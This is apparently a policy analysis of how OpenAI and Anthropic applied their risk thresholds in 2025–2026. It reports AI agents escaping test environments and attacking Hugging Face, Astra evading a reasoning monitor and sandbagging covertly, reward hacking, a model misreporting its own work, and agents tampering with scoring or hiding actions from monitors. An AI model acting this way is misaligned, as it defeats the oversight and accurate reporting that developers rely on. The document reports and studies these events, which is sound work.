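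The incident had exposed a flaw in how OpenAI applied its safeguards. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. Constantin reports that it was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Thresholds can fail in the same way, because a company that applies strong safeguards only after recognising a dangerous capability will have weak ones on a model that turns out to be more capable than expected.

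OpenAI therefore extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, but has not specified how strong.

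These rules apply earlier in a model's development than most of the old ones, and they require OpenAI to make measurable sacrifices for safety. They also make capability depend more directly on safeguards, as a developer with a risk target would want. But OpenAI introduced them after an accident, so they are also consistent with a company that has no coherent target and reacts to events.

The announcement did not include a new framework, and OpenAI still used the old one when it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Twelve days later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative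 to people", but also argued that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Such a limit would be new for OpenAI, since its thresholds had only determined which safeguards a model needed. A firm ceiling on capability would be easier to check than a ceiling on risk, and it would hold even if the company's risk estimates were too low. But it would not be a risk target, because it would not rise as safety techniques improved.

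### Legal requirements and independent ratings

California and the European Union have rules for how AI companies manage catastrophic risk, but they let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more detail. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. The tiers may describe capabilities, so a company can comply without stating a probability.

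OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53 sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what might later invalidate that judgement. The highest tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the compliance document omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law in places, and Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A company can therefore make more modest promises in the policy that regulators can enforce than in the one it is free to rewrite.

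The aviation and nuclear regulators described earlier set the acceptable level of risk themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process can prevent hasty decisions, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body it created.

Independent assessors gave the industry poor marks in 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave no company higher than a D for existential safety planning in either of its two assessments that year, although Anthropic earned a C+ overall. These grades cover much more than stated risk tolerance, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. A company could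 also improve its score by publishing clearer procedures without accepting any less risk.

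## Cases in which a model reached or might have reached a risk threshold

A safety framework reduces risk only if the company changes its plans when a model reaches a threshold, for example by releasing the model later, accepting lower sales or offering a less capable product. Economists call a constraint "binding" when it changes behavior in this way. Customers eventually got some version of every model in the table, and the longest known wait was about two months.

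| Model | What the company found | What its rule required | What it did | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It might give serious help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Applied them and released the model | Extra computing and a few more refusals |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It might help novices make biological weapons | "High" safeguards before release | Applied them and released the model | Refusals of some legitimate requests |
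| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "High" ability in cyberattacks | Safeguards against misuse and, critics say, misalignment | Released it and rejected the critics' reading | Nothing for the disputed safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Better at hacking than any earlier model | Nothing specific to hacking | Withheld it from general release | About two months of general sales |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Possibly, then definitely, "Critical" ability in cyberattacks | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Paused some work, then released it with restrictions | A delay of several weeks and heavy spending on security |

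### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Tests had not shown that the model exceeded the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. As its policy required, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof, a step called precautionary activation.

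Some of Anthropic's safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened users' requests and the model's answers for content related to a narrow range of weapons. Others protected the model from theft, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the company's servers.

There is no public evidence that any of this delayed the launch. In research published that January, Anthropic found that an early version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse roughly 0.4% more of ordinary traffic. Those are real burdens for a company short of chips, but small compared with holding back its best model.

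Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the ASL-3 security standard as it stood before 14 May, when version 2.2 of its policy dropped the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders. The change made little practical difference if Anthropic could already meet the standard, but if it couldn't, it changed the rule to fit the release, as a developer with a capability target would.

### OpenAI's first High rating for biology

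OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company outlined the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use software by itself. OpenAI treated the model as High although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

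OpenAI had safeguards running when it launched ChatGPT agent, which was somewhat more than its framework required. When a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards before it has made a formal finding.

OpenAI has kept the precaution much longer than the product that prompted it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the safety tests of its September 2026 model, still rated the model's biological abilities High as a precaution. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests. One of the three was a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. This scoring is cautious because a model may be able to answer questions that it refuses. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might still change the rating.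 After 14 months, it had kept the safeguards without establishing whether its models met the threshold for a High rating.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that with these safeguards on, Astra refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI gives vetted life-science organisations a less restricted version, which recovers some of the lost business. OpenAI has not said that the biology rating ever delayed a release.

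### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. Safety experts soon accused the company of omitting the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for large-scale use of such a model inside OpenAI. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives or works against its developers.

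OpenAI replied that the extra protections were necessary only when strong cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to act alone over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

The phrase does appear in OpenAI's framework, but in a description of the danger, which is that a model with both abilities might get around the company's monitoring and leave it unable to track any other risk. The list of required safeguards beside that description mentions misalignment without any such condition, so the critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose fairly well, since a model that soon loses its way without human help is less likely to escape. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question, so OpenAI's interpretation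 prevailed and the threshold did not constrain the company on this point.

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, acted on their own for days. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had raised the alarm in February, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The disputed safeguards were meant for this kind of event, but stricter compliance in February might not have prevented it, because the models were different and any protections OpenAI built might have failed.

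### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more expensive decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was small and weakly defended, but *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a collection of hacking challenges.

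Anthropic's formal thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage, so none of them required it to withhold a model for being good at hacking. It chose to withhold one anyway, and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

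Anthropic gave up roughly two months of general sales of its most capable model, and rivals had that time to catch up. This is good evidence that its leaders will accept some commercial loss to avoid adding risk. The loss was probably smaller than it looks, because early access to an exclusive model attracts large customers and the publicity was valuable.

The decision also fits a limit on marginal risk. In April no other model could do what Mythos did, so a general release would have added more risk then than after competitors had similar models. A limit on total risk would have given Anthropic less reason to relax its restrictions in June, except to the extent that its safeguards had improved.

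### The unreleased OpenAI model of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face raised the question of whether OpenAI had already passed its highest threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, real-world critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

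Either one triggers the framework's instruction to "halt further development".

Several experts told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to meet the threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it planned to have the safeguards ready before going further. The Midas Project's founder pointed out that the model had worked through a weekend, trying different routes into Hugging Face and combining several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the threshold but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

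The wording gave OpenAI room to disagree. The Midas Project's founder conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than any the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. On that reading, a model could break out of OpenAI's computers and into another company's and still not be Critical under the first condition. The second condition doesn't mention severity, so OpenAI would have had to argue instead that the strategy was not new or the target was not well protected. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't cross the line, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

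OpenAI has not publicly rated the model Critical. It later gave that rating to Astra, saying that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical and had played no part in the attack. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, but the Critical threshold never formally required it to.

### Astra and the instruction to halt

On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It announced this the next day and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

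OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that fell short of new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations already met the requirements, while a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

When OpenAI's current framework came out in 2025, Mowshowitz described a Critical capability as one at which a company should "not train further" and should ideally go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's text is more permissive because it lets the company write its own standard for ending a halt as soon as it needs one, so the company may never have to stop completely.

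The precautionary stage also made a complete halt easier to avoid. For 25 days OpenAI's position was that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly described Astra as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time. The company had applied tougher controls from the beginning, but the rule would have been a much clearer test if OpenAI had made the formal finding first.

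In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The update was still unfinished when Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI did not break a commitment, because it had stated only an expectation, but it had to decide what counted as sufficient protection when it already had the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company thought GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best model.

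### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. In one test it found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

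Outside testers were less certain that Astra could defeat the best defences. Irregular, a security company, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" category.

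OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was only High. It chose the higher rating, which counts in its favour, especially after its silence about the July model. But by September the higher rating was no longer an obstacle to release.

A later test supports the decision. In December, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had stronger security than the one Mythos had beaten in April and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in 11 of 12 attempts, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical problem stopped the other attempt. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful attacks are close to the second condition for Critical, which is an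 attack on a protected target without human direction.

The models had some advantages. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is strong evidence about the models' ability but no evidence about whether the released versions are safe enough.

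### OpenAI's case for releasing it

The release depended on those safeguards. OpenAI planned for two dangers, people using Astra to attack well-protected systems and Astra attacking something without permission.

OpenAI tried to prevent misuse by training Astra to refuse more reliably, adding classifiers that can block a harmful answer, and reserving the most advanced abilities for vetted users. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies searched for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it says it has mitigated.

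To guard against unauthorised action, OpenAI required each Astra model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and extended its internal monitoring to most of the ways customers use the model. It also ran tests, modelled on the July attack, that gave a model a task that was too hard and an opportunity to break into the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never tried.

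OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these measures, and the company's leadership decided they were enough. In its announcements, OpenAI cited its own safeguards to defend the release and did not claim that rivals had made Astra's extra risk negligible. Relying on safeguards is a more demanding standard than marginal risk alone, although the framework also allows the group to consider what other companies have released.

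Outsiders still can't tell how much risk the leadership accepted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the framework is not much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance for safeguards. In the Astra decision, for example, the 91.5% refusal rate applies to one layer of protection, and OpenAI published no estimate of how often an attacker would get past all of them or what harm would follow. Its internal report contains more detail, some of which would be useful to attackers.

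Monitoring was the weakest part of the case. According to the system card, Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its intentions. When testers told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, but caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This could undermine any capability threshold, because a model that hides its abilities can score below a threshold that its actual abilities exceed.

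OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) answers that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model even though the AI Security Institute, which noted that it had had limited time, had not been able to complete its own tests of how well monitors worked when Astra acted as an agent. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. At least in those situations, this finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date.

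### What the threshold cost OpenAI

OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders can't measure the delay. The company also said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It began many of these measures after the Hugging Face attack and would have needed them anyway.

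The rating had less effect on what customers could buy. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary users could get Astra to complete 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model. With Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90%. OpenAI therefore sold Astra under restrictions much like those on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it admitted people to the programme more slowly at first. It also kept launching cyber products during the delay. On 10 August it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

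By 11 September, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones. At that point, a shortage of computing power was limiting sales of the plan, rather than the Critical rating.

### Whether precautionary activation shows restraint

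One can read a company's decision to activate safeguards as a precaution as proof that its risk threshold constrains it even when it is unsure whether a model has reached that threshold. A company that wanted to avoid its own rules could insist on conclusive evidence, which may take a very long time to collect, as OpenAI's biology rating shows. Acting earlier means accepting some drawbacks from safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

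A more sceptical reading is that activating safeguards as a precaution lets a company release a model it might otherwise have to study for months. This reduces risk if the company would otherwise have released the model with no safeguards, but it gets a possibly dangerous model to the public sooner if the company would otherwise have waited for better evidence.

A hypothetical example helps show what we can learn from a company's decision to activate safeguards. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and that releasing such a model without safeguards would add four percentage points of catastrophic risk. The expected added risk is 1.2 percentage points. Safeguards that remove three quarters of that risk would reduce it to 0.3 points.

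Suppose a model would add 0.3 points of risk with safeguards active. A company that will accept half a point activates the safeguards and releases the model, while one that will accept only a tenth of a point holds it back. A company that will accept two points may also activate the safeguards, because they are cheap and please regulators and customers. Activation followed by release therefore shows that the company will tolerate at least 0.3 points. It suggests an upper limit only if the safeguards were expensive enough that a more tolerant company would not have used them.

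The safeguards for Opus 4 and for biology were probably not burdensome enough to reveal such a limit. Those for Astra were more burdensome, which makes them better evidence that OpenAI cared about the risk. But OpenAI still kept the capability it had planned and added safeguards until it was willing to release the model. A developer aiming for a set level of capability would do this, and so would one aiming for a set level of risk, if its safeguards had brought the risk back to an acceptable level. OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check whether its safeguards did that.

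Vague wording makes the sceptical reading more plausible. OpenAI interpreted the wording to decide which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed, whether the July model counted as Critical, and how much work on Astra had to stop. Each time, the interpretation it chose made it easier to continue. The main exception is its Critical rating for Astra.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up considerably more a few weeks later, in late September, when it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned next model for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task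 and reporting honestly to users.

OpenAI abandoned this model after finishing it, rather than adding safeguards until it could release it, as it did with Astra. It did so shortly before its developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. This is better evidence that the company has a minimum standard it will lose money to keep. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because customers dislike a model that misreports its work and the company had been under intense scrutiny for months. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

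The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 concerned the model's behaviour and was not one of the framework's capability thresholds. No threshold had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos either. In both cases, the leaders gave up a general release that their published thresholds would have allowed. Their judgement can therefore be stricter than their written rules, but outsiders cannot know in advance when it will be, and the same leaders could decide differently about the next model.

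## The training pauses of 2026

The training pauses of 2026 are the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI companies. In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange changes one factor and leaves the others much the same. In July, OpenAI learned that its models could do more damage than it had thought, while its competitors and release plans stayed roughly the same. A developer that sets its pace according to risk should have slowed down then.

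The experiment isn't clean, because the public soon learned the same news. Politicians, investors and OpenAI's own staff also reacted to it, so the company may have been responding to them as much as to the danger.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, an incident that OpenAI (2026) called unprecedented. One of the models involved was an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and removed its researchers' access to it. The company had never meant to release that model, so it did not give up a planned product by doing this.

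OpenAI then paused several other types of work for different lengths of time. It immediately paused inference (running a trained model) in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when OpenAI described these pauses on 18 August. The company announced no halt to pretraining, and its public products kept running.

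OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the trigger. Its August announcement cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That may be true of the broader programme, but the halt to code-running jobs began straight after the incident and was plainly a reaction to it. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

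Sam Altman explained the principle behind the pause in a post on X, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This is close to describing a risk target, except that the test is what OpenAI's leaders feel. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training before starting the largest run. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it is unclear whether or when the run went ahead.

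The monitoring that OpenAI introduced may slow its work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates an overhead of about 20%, though it says this varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips would complete about a sixth less of the monitored work, equivalent to losing two months of it every year. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring in place, this lasting burden would be better evidence of a changed policy than a two-week pause.

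### Anthropic's pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the models could get online without breaking out. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

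Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had paused some work in response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. The company also stopped training those models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a company may use many at once. Training in the other environments could continue, so the halt was narrower than headlines about paused training implied.

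The conditions for restarting were fairly concrete. Anthropic built a classifier to detect models that were probing or escaping their environments, and added it to the higher-risk environments before using them again. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier. An engineer could tell whether each step was complete, which is harder with a condition like "more evidence of alignment". But we can't tell from these steps how much remaining risk Anthropic was willing to accept.

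Anthropic still launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed the pause, and gave approved partners access to Mythos 5.1. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations did. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. It did arrange outside scrutiny of the July incidents by signing an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gave METR wide access to the company's transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

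### What Anthropic said in mid-August

On 14 August, two weeks before disclosing its own pause, Anthropic seemed to reject the idea, saying that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause, and Axios described a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

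Anthropic has not given exact dates for its pause. It came after the incidents reported on 30 July, lasted "several weeks", and was mostly over by 31 August. If it lasted at least three weeks, it must have begun by 10 August and was almost certainly under way on 14 August.

The two positions are compatible, because a company can stop the riskiest parts of a model's training without believing that it needs to halt the whole model. Still, Anthropic left outsiders with the wrong impression for about two weeks, and the contrast Axios drew between the companies largely reflected what each had disclosed. The dates also make it unlikely that Anthropic was copying OpenAI's reinforcement-learning pause, which OpenAI did not make public until 18 August. OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic's decision to talk about its own pause, because by then Anthropic had seen OpenAI receive credit for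 one.

### Interruptions before the summer

Anthropic had interrupted its work twice before any of these incidents. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic restored a copy of the model from before this behaviour, changed the environments and trained it again.

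In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff were creating environments faster than the company could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and it returned those to use only after repairing them.

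That month it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

These interruptions are better evidence of a risk target than the summer pauses, because Anthropic acted on problems it had found itself, before any public embarrassment. But faulty training tasks also make a worse product, so a company interested only in capability would want to repair them. The freeze also applied only to changes in the environments, not to training as a whole. The transfer of product engineers is harder to explain commercially, although Anthropic's worries included the theft of its models, which would hurt the business as well as the public.

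Anthropic later tested whether flawed environments make models more dangerous. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment exaggerates the normal danger because Anthropic chose the worst environments it could find, but it gives a good reason to think that pausing training to repair flawed environments makes the model safer.

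### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff stepped in three minutes later. This was a clear improvement on July, when nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

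Stopping the agent took longer, and staff ended the training run only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed. If the alert was serious enough to fall under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any inference in which they used tools. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the pause covered only internal research, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers carried on. OpenAI also decided never to restart the run in which the escape happened, even though that run's scoring already penalised such behaviour. It planned a new run with more alignment measures.

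According to TechSpot, OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September. If so, OpenAI paused over an event that it had caught itself and that nobody outside had complained about, which makes the pause more creditable. But OpenAI waited five days to announce it. The news came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. This timing made the website incidents look like the cause of the pause, and OpenAI may have chosen it to offset the bad news.

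The company told Condon that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. On 28 September it described a more demanding standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

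### How the September pause ended

Training resumed three days later, on 1 October, but the public did not learn of this until 23 October. The halt had lasted at least six days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred its training systems from the internet and assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting training. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the internet relies on.

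OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discusses agents that escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are fairly good evidence that OpenAI tested its defences seriously, since a superficial exercise would probably not have turned up new flaws. They are weaker evidence that the defences were then adequate, because a search that found this many problems may well have missed others.

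The tests were also OpenAI's own. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

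The standard for restarting seems to have changed between the two pauses. In August, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before starting its largest training run. The tests before the October restart mostly concerned containment, meaning whether a model could escape if it tried. Containment is easier to test, and a company that doubts its alignment methods has good reason to rely on it. But a developer holding to one level of risk would need to explain how much extra containment makes up for the missing evidence of alignment.

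### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not announced comparable pauses by the start of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a pause. Any of the three could have stopped some work privately, as Anthropic did for most of August, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that they continued as normal.

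If they did carry on, an accident alone isn't enough to make a company pause. Axios reported in August that every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. OpenAI's was the most serious, but Anthropic paused even though its models had only used access that somebody had left open. The difference might come from the companies' attitudes to risk, but it could equally come from how much danger their models posed or how much attention their accidents received.

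### Reactions to the pauses

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defended the company's summer pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing means labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. OpenAI had described its aim similarly, as taking the time it needed to meet its standards.

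Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses "a good first step". But he told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

Adler's position is stronger, at least from an outsider's point of view. Toner's approach works well if a company sets reasonable standards and applies them honestly, and a fixed delay would be pointless if the safeguards were ready sooner. But outsiders who don't know the standard can't tell what "enough time" means. Anthropic published no dates for its pause, and OpenAI disclosed the October restart three weeks late, so nobody outside the companies could have checked either decision while it still mattered.

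Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wondered whether the summer pauses were a success for the employees' letter on pacing. He added that next time the companies should act "proactively", before agents got out of control. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* called the pauses a good place to start, but expressed scepticism because of the "brute momentum" of market competition.

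### Stock-market listings, departures and chips

Both companies were preparing stock-market listings, which gave them reason to look careful but also not to fall behind. Nolan describes them as competing to seem more safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lost customers. A short, well-publicised pause would serve both aims. But this explanation does not fit some of the facts well. Anthropic kept its pause quiet for weeks, and OpenAI began its September pause after Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026.

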